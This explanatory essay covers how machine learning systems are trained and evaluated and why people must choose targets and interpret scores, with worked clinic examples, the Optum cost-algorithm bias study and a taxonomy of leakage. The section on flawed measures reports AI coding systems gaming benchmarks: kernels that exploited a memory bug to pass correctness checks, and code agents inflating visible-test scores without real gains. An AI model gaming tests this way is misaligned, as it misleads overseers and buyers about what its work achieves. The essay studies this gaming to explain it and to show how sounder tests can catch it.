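# Why machine learning needs human judgement, and how to tell what a learned system actually does

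## What a learning algorithm does and what it leaves to people

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a program works out a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Speech recognition, credit scoring, medical risk scores and the large language models behind chatbots all use it. People supply the examples and decide what the program should predict and how to count its mistakes. A learning algorithm then searches for a rule that does well by that count. Engineers, lawyers and regulators disagree about how much human judgement is still needed once the algorithm works well, and where in the process it belongs. Their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what training and testing involve.

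### Training on examples

Suppose a clinic wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments, and it has records of several thousand past appointments. Each record shows whether the patient came and a few facts the clinic knew beforehand, such as how many days ahead the patient booked and how often they had missed appointments before. The target is the quantity that a system learns to predict. Here it is 1 if the patient missed the appointment and 0 if they came.

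A model is a formula that turns the known facts into a forecast, in this case a number between 0 and 1. It contains adjustable numbers called parameters, one of which might set how much each earlier absence raises the forecast. The algorithm chooses between parameter settings using a loss function, which measures how wrong the forecasts are. Training makes this loss as small as possible. A common choice of loss is the squared difference between forecast and outcome. If a patient missed the appointment and the forecast was 0.3, the loss is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. With a forecast of 0.4, it would have been 0.36.

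Training usually starts from arbitrary parameters. The algorithm computes forecasts for a batch of past appointments and averages their losses. It then uses calculus to work out whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower that average, moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it, and repeats the process with the next batch. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) describes training as this gradual adjustment of parameters, but uses the broader term "objective function", which also covers systems that maximise a reward.

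The algorithm's calculations don't include the clinic's reasons for wanting forecasts. The clinic may want fewer empty slots, or it may want to find patients who are too ill to travel. If the receptionists used to mark patients as absent when they had phoned to cancel, the algorithm will fit that habit as closely as anything else in the records.

### Held-out tests and two kinds of error

A low loss on the training data is weak evidence that a model will work on new cases, because a model with enough parameters can reproduce its examples and still do badly on the next patient. So practitioners keep some examples, called the held-out test set, out of training and use them to estimate performance on new cases. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt calls this split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends: model builders may do anything they like with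 the training data, and models are ranked by their performance on the test data. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents the split as a promise that the algorithm will have access only to the training data when it fits the model, and people have to keep that promise.

A test of this kind involves two quantities. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, define the first, the empirical error, as the average loss over the test cases:

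$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here *f* is the model, *n* the number of test cases, *x* what the clinic knew about a case, *y* what happened, and ℓ the measure of error. That measure need not be the loss function used in training. The second quantity is the expected error, the average over the whole population from which the cases come:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X), Y)]$$

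Anyone can compute the empirical error, but the clinic cares about the expected error, which nobody can observe directly because that would take an unlimited supply of cases.

Ten held-out appointments and two rival models are enough to show the calculation.

| Appointment | Outcome | Forecast, model A | Squared error, A | Forecast, model B | Squared error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
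| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Average | | | 0.170 | | 0.136 |

One measure treats any forecast above 0.5 as a prediction that the patient will stay away, and counts 1 for each wrong prediction and 0 for each right one. Model A is wrong about appointments 5 and 6, so its empirical error is 0.2. Model B is wrong about 5, 6 and 9, which gives 0.3. A is better by this measure, but B has the lower squared error, 0.136 against 0.170, because A's two wrong forecasts were close to 0 or 1 and B's three were close to 0.5. The ten outcomes can't settle which measure to use, because that depends on what the clinic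 does with the forecasts. A clinic that phones every patient with a forecast above 0.5 has reason to prefer the first measure, while one that double-books slots according to how probable an absence is has reason to prefer squared error.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow someone to treat the empirical error as an estimate of the expected error. The test cases must be independent of the models, which rules out training on them. They must also be independent draws from one unchanging population, and there must be enough of them. Ten is far too few. A model with an expected error of 0.1 makes exactly two mistakes in ten about 19 times in 100, and a model with an expected error of 0.3 does so about 23 times in 100, so two mistakes hardly help to tell such models apart. The three conditions are not strictly necessary, and weaker versions can be enough if wider margins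 of error are acceptable. When the conditions hold, the clinic has learned roughly how wrong this model will be, by this measure, on appointments like these.

### Benchmarks and the common task framework

A benchmark is a shared task, with fixed data and a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka break it into four parts: a learning problem that fixes the target, a dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. The learning problem is to say which digit an image shows, and the metric is the share of images the model gets right. The most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan. For several years Yann LeCun, one of MNIST's creators,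 kept an informal leaderboard on a personal website. In February 1999 its error rates ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for the best neural network. Current methods have an error rate of about 0.13%, and researchers regard the task as solved.

Even the split between training and test data in MNIST was a human decision. In the source data, the training digits came from US Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. Because these are different populations, a test score on that split would not have estimated the expected error on the employees' handwriting or on a mixture of the two. MNIST's creators shuffled the groups together before splitting them. The test score could then estimate the expected error on the mixture, but the shuffle also removed a harder test of whether a model trained on the employees' digits can read the students'.

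Bill Highleyman set out many of the principles of this approach in 1959, in work on handwritten characters, and sent the data to colleagues, but the approach did not catch on. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Researchers failed to meet promises on that scale, and by the mid-1980s funders had grown wary. In response, Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, had the National Institute of Standards and Technology create and curate shared speech data, and graded his programme by results on them. The programme's TIMIT dataset, with 6,300 utterances from 630 speakers, came out as a prototype in December 1988, already split into training and test sets.

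This arrangement, the common task framework, began as an attempt to guard against fraud, according to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011). Kenneth Church, a computational linguist, called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and remembered that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. At about the same time, David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online at the University of California, Irvine, and machine learning researchers began using them to compare results. Church and Hestness (2019) recall in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that language research papers rarely had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but that ten years later it was unusual to leave one out.

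Held-out scores have been the field's standard of evidence ever since. Statisticians prescribed keeping test sets hidden, but researchers put theirs on the internet and competed for the best scores on them for years. Hardt thinks that this should have failed but largely did not. Models that ranked higher on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also ranked higher on other image datasets, although their accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets. With language models trained on text from the web, the rankings are also in doubt, because the people running a test often cannot know what was in the model's training data.

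### The argument for human judgement

The case for needing someone's judgement, on top of the algorithm and the score, runs as follows.

1. Training adjusts parameters to lower a given loss on given data, and refers to nothing beyond them. (Logical: this is what training is.)
2. The loss function, the target and the data come from outside the training run, and whoever supplied them could have supplied others. (Logical.)
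3. What they supplied often differs from what they wanted, by enough to matter. (Empirical.)
4. Models that work in different ways can earn the same score. (Logical.)
5. Such models often behave differently once people use them. (Empirical.)
6. So anyone who means to rely on the system has to question its objective and interpret its score. (Conclusion.)

Automating the choice of loss function does not get round the second premise, because a program needs a criterion to choose by, and that criterion has to come from somewhere. The people choosing don't always have worked-out reasons either. In the standard ImageNet competition, 118 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog, so "accuracy on ImageNet" has partly meant accuracy on dogs. *Datasets* reports that the motive for the exact selection of categories is not entirely clear.

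The third premise is a matter of degree. Rudner and Toner hold that designers of learning systems have to write down a simplified, measurable proxy for what they really want, and that machine learning has advanced fastest where a good enough proxy was easy to find. Misclassifying as few training images as possible turned out to be close to recognising images, and predicting the next word was surprisingly close to answering sensibly. They concluded in 2021 that machine learning would suit only narrow, tightly prescribed settings until designers had better ways to convey complex objectives. Developers have not kept to such settings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes agents built for many uses without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every failure in advance.

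Arithmetic is enough to establish the fourth premise. A model can make two mistakes on ten yes-or-no cases in 45 different ways, and all of them give an error rate of 0.2. Two models can also give identical answers on a whole test set and disagree on every other case. Church and Hestness give real examples of scores that need interpreting. On Visual Genome, a collection of labelled images, a system's first label matched the answer key about half the time. They think the system was better than that, because the key allows only one label for each region of a picture. If "cap", "hat" and "baseball cap" would all be fair descriptions, two of them count as errors. In tagging words by part of speech, the score can make systems look better than they are. The systems agree with human judges about as often as the judges agree with one another, which suggests human-level performance, but some of the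 systems' errors are ones no person would make.

The logical premises hold for any instrument, even a bathroom scale, so they cannot show why machine learning in particular needs human judgement. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third and fifth premises, which later sections test against evidence. The conclusion is only that "someone" must do the questioning and interpreting. Concluding that it must be a person requires a further empirical premise, that no AI system can yet do this work well enough, and that premise also needs evidence.

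### Two senses of "human in the loop"

People often express this conclusion by saying that a system needs a human in the loop. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase to aviation, where the human prevents unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions, and to machine learning, where human responses provide data for further training. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that it covers both an annotator who labels the examples a system is least certain about and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

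The argument above depends most on the distinction between design judgement and case review. Design judgement means human decisions about the objective, the data, the test and the meaning of the results. The clinic director exercised it in choosing to predict absences and in choosing the measure of error. Case review means a person checking individual outputs, with the power to overturn them, as the receptionist does when going down today's list and striking off a patient who has just rung to confirm.

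Legal writers usually use "human in the loop" to mean someone who reviews individual cases. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) defines the term as "an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision" because most regulators think of it that way, but criticises this definition as misleading. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop to requirements, design, development, use and governance, so it covers people who build the system as well as those who review its decisions.

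The terms "in", "on" and "over" the loop have no agreed meaning. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines a person "in" the loop as one who approves each decision, a person "on" the loop as one who monitors and steps in at exceptions, and a person "over" the loop as one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. By these definitions, design judgement would mostly belong to the person "over" the loop. But the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines, as summarised in the law firm Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, put involvement in the design cycle "on" the loop.

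Baum and Laux set aside a developer's design choices and classify people's involvement in the running system by its causal role. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process runs by default but they can stop or change it. A receptionist who must approve every reminder call before it goes out is in the loop, and one who can cancel a scheduled call is on the loop. Both receptionists are reviewing calls.

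The six-step argument supports human judgement in design but has no bearing on whether people should review individual cases. A clinic could examine its objective carefully and still let the system ring patients unsupervised, or it could have a receptionist approve every call for years without anyone asking whether "missed" was the right target. Experiments are needed to find out whether a reviewer improves the results. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI systems weakens the abilities that reviewing requires.

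### Knowing what the model ought to do

Engineers need design judgement when they debug. In *Q&A*, a reader asks Skycak why one cannot just find an algorithm that solves the problem. Skycak replies that one can in theory, but in practice the first attempt usually does not work. Fixing it means spotting differences between what the model is doing and what it should be doing, which requires understanding the problem well enough to run some sanity checks.

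Imagine that the clinic's model gives every Monday appointment a chance of about 0.9 that the patient will be absent. The code runs, and the model's score on held-out records is excellent. Then a receptionist remembers that the clinic was shut on most Mondays last year for building work, and that the booking software logged all those patients as absent. The held-out records came from the same software, so they contain the same mistake, and it doesn't lower the score. Only someone who has some idea of what a normal Monday looks like has a reason to investigate.

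Skycak's other reason is that people often have to supply the labels, so they must be able to do the task, even if they cannot explain how. This reason is somewhat weaker now, because predicting the next word needs no human annotation, as Hardt notes, and a language model can train on whatever text its developers collect. The debugging reason still holds, but it gets harder to act on as models improve. Hardt warns that researchers are running out of ways to test systems whose abilities exceed those of the people evaluating them. Checking a result is sometimes easier than producing it. For example, a mediocre chess player can see who won a game between two much better players. Long passages of text or code are harder to check, since there is often no single correct answer to compare them with.

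## Choosing what the algorithm should predict or optimise

The clinic's Monday forecasts were wrong because the booking software had logged absences that never happened. But even accurate records can supply the wrong target. If the clinic director mainly wants to find patients who are too ill to travel, a perfect forecast of absences is not enough, because it does not distinguish them from patients who forgot or could not get off work. A held-out test would not reveal either problem.

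### From a decision to a target

A developer can examine a target before training anything, in five steps:

1. Name the decision that the forecast will inform.
2. Name the outcome that the decision should improve.
3. Name the proxy, the measurable quantity that will serve as the target.
4. List the ways in which the proxy and the outcome can come apart.
5. Test for that gap on cases where both are available.

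The second and third steps are easy to run together. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) separates them by calling the outcome a developer cares about the "construct" and its recorded stand-in the "target variable". For hiring software, the construct is job performance, and the target variable depends on the job: number of sales for a sales representative, staying a year for a flight attendant, average client rating for a tutor. In *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, a 2023 talk on heart attacks, Obermeyer suggested asking which variable the AI is predicting and how one would get the data if money were no object. Doctors care about a blocked coronary artery, but a dataset contains only stand-ins such as a pattern on a heart tracing or a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Imagining the ideal measurement gives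 the developer a standard for judging these stand-ins.

For the fourth step, Wang and colleagues list several sources of mismatch. Sometimes nobody can observe the construct. The developer's aim may also differ from the public's, as when a police force wants more speeding tickets and everyone else wants safer roads. Or a single number may have to stand for several aims, as in college admissions. Rudner and Toner recommend also asking what perverse behaviour optimising for any given objective could encourage. Their example is a tool that Amazon developed to find strong candidates by rating résumés from one to five stars. The developers trained it on the résumés of people Amazon had already hired, and it learned to give lower ratings to résumés with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to discover this.

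The fifth step doesn't require a model, only a table comparing the proxy with the outcome. If the records don't include the outcome, someone has to collect it for a sample. The clinic could call 200 patients whom the software marked absent and ask what happened. If 60 of them had phoned to cancel, the director would know that about 30% of the patients marked absent had cancelled.

### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

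American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to choose patients for them. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, had unusual access to one such product's inputs, scores and objective, and to data on what later happened to the patients. Wang and colleagues identify the product as ImpactPro, made by Optum. By industry estimates, health organisations apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

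The decision was whom to enrol in the programme, and the outcome that mattered was how much each patient would benefit. That is hard to estimate because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the programme. Health systems therefore used need as a proxy for benefit, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The manufacturer then used a patient's total medical costs in the coming year as a proxy for need.

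The algorithm used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but excluded race. The software automatically put patients forward for enrolment if their risk score was at or above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who decided whether the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues examined risk scores from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

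The algorithm looked almost unbiased when judged on cost, the target it was built to predict. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. But Black patients were less healthy than White patients with the same scores, with higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

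The explanation is that hospitals and insurers spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the difference is $1,801 a year. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other obstacles to getting care, such as transport, jobs and child care, and to distrust between Black patients and the health system. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that more of them took up preventive care when the doctor was Black. The fifth step is meant to find gaps like the one in spending, and a table of spending by race and number of chronic conditions is enough to show it.

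Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on enrolment with a simulation. They repeatedly replaced healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation measured need by counting chronic conditions, and a different measure would give a different figure.

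They also trained three new models on the hospital's data in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on the one-third of the data they had held out. Avoidable costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of avoidable costs | Their share of active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
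|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but the gaps were small, at most 4.4 percentage points in the three columns on costs and conditions. A buyer comparing the models on predictive performance would have seen little difference between them, even though the share of Black patients in the top group was nearly twice as high with the last model as with the first.

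Doctors had a chance to correct the original scores, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's own test (P = 0.83). Picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%. Enrolment also depended on administrative rules, so the comparison does not isolate the doctors' effect, but a better target would have changed the share of Black patients far more than their case review did.

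The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data from 3,695,943 patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Working with Obermeyer and colleagues, it kept the inputs and training process and changed only the target, to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. According to *Research Insights*, a summary by NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, the researchers then offered free help to remove bias from other health-care algorithms.

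Health systems still select patients by predicted cost. In December 2024 the University of California, Los Angeles began using a new method to enrol some of its older patients in a care-management programme, according to the trial record *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*. The trial, for which UCLA Health is listed as recruiting, is open only to patients with high predicted costs over the next 12 months. The programme's stated goal is to reduce the use of care, so predicted cost suits it better than it would suit a programme for the sickest patients. But people who get less care than they need will still have low predicted costs. UCLA can check for this by comparing the health of different groups at equal predicted cost, as Obermeyer and colleagues did.

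### Records of who seeks care

Predicting recorded illness instead of cost narrows the gap but does not close it. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) had already warned that health data measure inputs and outcomes imperfectly, so algorithms can reproduce or even magnify existing errors. Health records reflect who seeks care as well as who is ill, because a diagnosis is recorded only if a patient seeks care, a doctor orders the right test and someone enters the result.

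Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have diabetes. In the first, 90 have been diagnosed; in the second, where the nearest surgery is an hour away, only 60 have. A model that predicts recorded diabetes perfectly will put the rates at 9% and 6%. If the health service sends its one screening nurse to the district with the higher predicted rate, the nurse can find at most 10 new cases, while 40 people in the other district remain undiagnosed. If the nurse finds all 10, the recorded rates will be 10% and 6%, and a model trained on the new records will favour the first district even more strongly.

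Inputs have the same weakness. A patient may have many past visits because they are ill or because they live near the clinic. The count of chronic conditions in the 2019 study also came from diagnoses, so if doctors missed more illness in Black patients, the true difference was larger than the reported 4.8 against 3.8. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis, but they exist only for people who came in.

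### What each kind of mistake costs

After choosing a target, people must still decide how high a forecast should be before someone acts on it. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to act when there was no need (a false alarm) compared with failing to act when there was (a miss). It also depends on whether the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. If they are, about 8 in every 100 patients with a forecast of 0.08 turn out to have the condition.

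Let *p* be a calibrated probability. Acting risks a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Holding back risks a miss, with an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a miss. It pays to act when the first is smaller:

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{alarm}} < p\,C_{\text{miss}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

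If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 19, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/20, or 0.05. For a patient with a probability of 0.08, the expected harm is 0.92 from acting and 1.52 from holding back, so acting is right even though the patient is probably healthy. If both errors were equally harmful, the threshold would be 0.5. The figure of 19 can't come from the records. Someone has to decide how much worse a miss is, and a doctor, a patient and an insurer may disagree.

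Engineers often build such costs into the loss function, so that training penalises misses more heavily from the start. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, tested this practice on chest X-rays and on ordinary photographs. They supposed that missing a case of pneumonia was 99 times as bad as a false alarm. One set of neural networks trained with that weighting in the loss. Another trained with the ordinary loss, and the researchers adjusted the forecasts afterwards. With two classes, the adjustment turns a probability *q* into

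$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

which exceeds 0.5 whenever *q* exceeds 0.01, the threshold that the cost formula gives for costs of 1 and 99.

Autor and colleagues then scored both sets of models by the weighted loss, which the first set had been trained to minimise. Over five runs on pneumonia, the average loss was 0.805 for weighted training and 0.749 for ordinary training with adjustment, where lower is better. The worst adjusted run, at 0.755, beat the best weighted one, at 0.796. Adjustment afterwards also had the lower average loss in all six other comparisons, which covered three more chest conditions, a weighting by rarity and two sets of photographs. The final yes-or-no diagnoses improved less, and for two of the chest conditions they did not improve on average.

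The result is surprising because we would expect a network to do best on the measure it was trained on. Autor and colleagues explain that the loss function determines both the forecast the network gives for a patient and how strongly training pushes it to tell patients apart. The 99-to-1 weighting sets the forecasts correctly but weakens the push. If three patients' true chances of pneumonia, given their X-rays, are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the best weighted forecasts for them are about 0.917, 0.990 and 0.999. Learning to tell the second patient from the third barely changes the forecasts and so barely lowers the loss, which means training does little to teach the network the difference. Increasing all the weights together does not help, because engineers would have to make each training step smaller to match.

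The relative harm of different errors still has to be taken into account, since ordinary training without the adjustment did worse than weighted training. Charles Elkan, a computer scientist, conjectured in 2001 that it might matter little whether this was done during training or afterwards. The new results suggest that it can matter a good deal, but they come from image classification, and Autor and colleagues accept that weighting might work better where the early stages of learning are very easy. Adjusting afterwards also has a practical advantage, because a hospital that revises the 99 can move the threshold the same day without training a new network.

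### How an optimiser exploits a flawed measure

Mistakes in weighting the loss are fairly mild, because the measure still rewards good forecasts. Some measures contain a flaw that lets a useless result score better than a good one. Suppose that one candidate program in 1,000 triggers a fault in the timing code and appears to run 50 times faster than it does. The chance of meeting the fault is about 1% for someone who tries ten programs and 99% for someone who tries 5,000. Because a search keeps the highest score, it returns the program that triggered the fault. Searches that build each new candidate on the best ones so far can find such a program sooner. This can happen without any intention to cheat. Rudner and Toner give the example of a captive dolphin in Mississippi that earned fish for bringing rubbish to its handler, and began hiding rubbish and tearing off small pieces to hand in one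 at a time.

In February 2025 the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels and an evolutionary search to improve them. Kernels are small programs that run neural networks on graphics chips, and CUDA is Nvidia's platform for writing them. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), the company reported kernels 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch, a widely used software library. A kernel counted as a success if a checking program found that it ran fast and gave the right output.

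Outside readers soon found problems. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*. Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, found a subtle bug in the code. He said Sakana had run its benchmark twice with wildly different results, which should have made the company stop and think. Sakana apologised. It said in a statement carried by *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that its system had found a "memory exploit" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

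*Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a model to write kernels, describes a bug of this type in KernelBench, the set of tasks that Sakana used. The test ran a reference program first and left the correct answer in memory. The kernel under test could then reuse that memory for its own output, so a kernel that computed only part of the answer could pass because the rest was already there. In *KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, which makes the benchmark, lists the extreme case of a kernel that does nothing and therefore runs very fast. The fix described in *Kevin* is to run the new kernel before the reference program, when the answer is not yet in memory.

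*Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from Sakana, measured how much such flaws could inflate a result. A kernel-writing system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times after the researchers removed the tasks with exploitable flaws. Some of the kernels that passed had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. The researchers' replacement benchmark varies the inputs and starting conditions and times each kernel in several ways. The system still did useful work on this benchmark, with speedups of up to 2.5 times.

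A sounder objective can also make false results easier to spot. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, that speedup is measured against an existing program, while engineers want to get close to what the chip can do. They calculate a minimum running time for each task from the number of operations, the amount of data to move and the chip's peak speeds. A kernel scores 0.5 if it matches a reference solution and 1 if it reaches the minimum time. If a kernel seems to beat that time, either the timing or the calculation must be wrong. Even so, when Lin and colleagues ran their own AI agent on the tasks, they flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming the test, and their checks may have missed others.

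More optimisation tends to widen the gap between a system's score and the result people want. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which agents built on three leading models improved code against one set of tests, while a second, more realistic set stayed hidden. The score rose on the visible tests without any gain on the hidden ones in 73.8% of the kernel optimisations and 46.8% of cases on a set of algorithm-design problems. The overall share rose from 26.4% at 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8% at 100. These counts would include code that fitted the visible tests too closely as well as code that exploited a bug, but either would disappoint a buyer. Prompting the agents to criticise their own work cut the rate by 17 to 19 percentage points in some kernel experiments but had no consistent effect on the algorithm problems. The researchers could measure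 the gap because the agents could not optimise against the hidden tests.

### The case against predicting individuals' futures

Wang and colleagues object to all systems that use what they call predictive optimisation, which means using machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. Better targets and sounder tests would not satisfy them. Bail, hiring and loan decisions can all be made this way. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight in detail. They concluded that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate", so a developer should have to justify a system before anyone uses it.

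Wang and colleagues illustrate the argument with an imaginary American state that abolishes the minimum driving age and licenses anyone who passes a driving test and has a low predicted risk of accidents. Accidents are rare, so the developers use speeding violations as a proxy. Wealth and neighbourhood predict risk, families move house to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who pass conclude that they are safe and drive less carefully. Wang and colleagues expect readers to find the scheme absurd, but argue that most existing uses of such predictions are no better and that people have grown used to them.

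They also object that, even with a perfect target, a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be very likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, in which case extra tutoring is wasted. Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. In the clinic's case, suppose a reminder call costs £1, an empty slot costs £20 and a call always saves the slot. A false alarm then costs £1 and a miss a net £19, so the clinic should ring anyone whose chance of absence exceeds 0.05. If calls work only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.10, even though the forecasts are the same. The clinic therefore needs to know how well calls work, which records of who missed appointments do not show.

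Other objections concern accuracy and redress. In one study, COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than people with little or no experience of criminal justice. A simple formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had access to 137. In the Netherlands, a system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many because of incorrect data they had no way to challenge, and the government resigned over it.

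Decisions made without an algorithm also rest on proxies. A judge setting bail can't observe future crimes either, and must rely on past convictions and personal impressions. Wang and colleagues make much of this argument themselves. Human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased, and a judge need not state any goal. Written rules tend to be crude, and officials seldom test whether they work. *Diagnosing Physician Error*, by Mullainathan and Obermeyer, provides direct evidence of human error in medicine. It compared doctors' decisions to test for heart attacks with a model's estimates of risk, then used patients' outcomes to separate mistakes from cases where the doctors judged the risk better than the model. Doctors were testing many patients whose risk was predictably low and who gained nothing from the test.

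This reply is strongest where the outcome doesn't depend much on the institution making the decision. A heart attack happens whether or not a doctor expected it, although an untested patient may never get the diagnosis. An arrest depends partly on where the police patrol, so re-arrest is a poor standard for judging either a bail algorithm or a judge. The reply also doesn't help people who need to contest a decision, or address cases where the forecast is right and the intervention wrong. Some economists hold that many policy problems need only a forecast, just as someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only to know if it will rain. Wang and colleagues looked for real examples and found none in which the choice of intervention could be left out. All four have since co-written, with a larger group, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and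 colleagues, 2025), which examines the link between prediction and intervention.

The mismatch between proxy and outcome is therefore a weak reason to presume against algorithms in particular, since judges and written rules have it too. A written target is also easier to examine than an unspoken one. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the health-care disparity to its cause because the software was explicitly designed to predict cost, and the manufacturer could reduce the disparity by changing one variable. Nobody can trace and correct the habits of several thousand doctors that way. But those doctors would not all have made the same mistake, whereas every hospital that bought the software got the same target.

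## Checking the score: unseen cases, base rates and chance

A reported score can mislead even when the target is well chosen. Suppose a company offers the clinic a model that predicts missed appointments, and its predictions were correct for 90% of held-out appointments. That figure estimates how the model will do on new appointments if the test records were independent of the model, came from the same population as the clinic's future patients, and there were enough of them. The director can check the first condition by tracing where each record and input came from, the second by comparing the test cases with the clinic's own, and the third with a short calculation. Even if all three conditions hold, 90% may be a poor score. If patients miss only 5% of appointments, a program that always predicts attendance is right 95% of the time.

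### How leakage inflates a score

Leakage happens when a system gets information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. It usually makes the score too high. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) distinguish eight types in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*. Some of the examples below are theirs, and the rest come from the imaginary clinic.

| Type of leakage | Example |
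|---|---|
| No test set | The clinic scores its model on the appointments it trained on. |
| Processing training and test data together | An analyst copies the records of rare cases to balance the data and only then splits it, so copies of one record land on both sides. |
| Choosing inputs with the test data in view | An analyst uses all the records to find the ten facts that best predict absence, then sets some records aside for testing. |
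| Duplicates | The booking system holds the same appointment twice, once in each set. |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from whether the patient takes drugs for it. |
| Data from the future | The clinic trains on appointments from 2025 and tests on appointments from 2024. |
| Related cases | Tissue samples from one patient appear in both sets, although the claim is about new patients. |
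| Unrepresentative test cases | A study of autism diagnosis leaves out borderline cases, which are often the hardest. |

Unrepresentative test cases are really a failure of the second condition, and earlier work did not count them as leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan do, because such cases inflate the score in the same way as other leakage.

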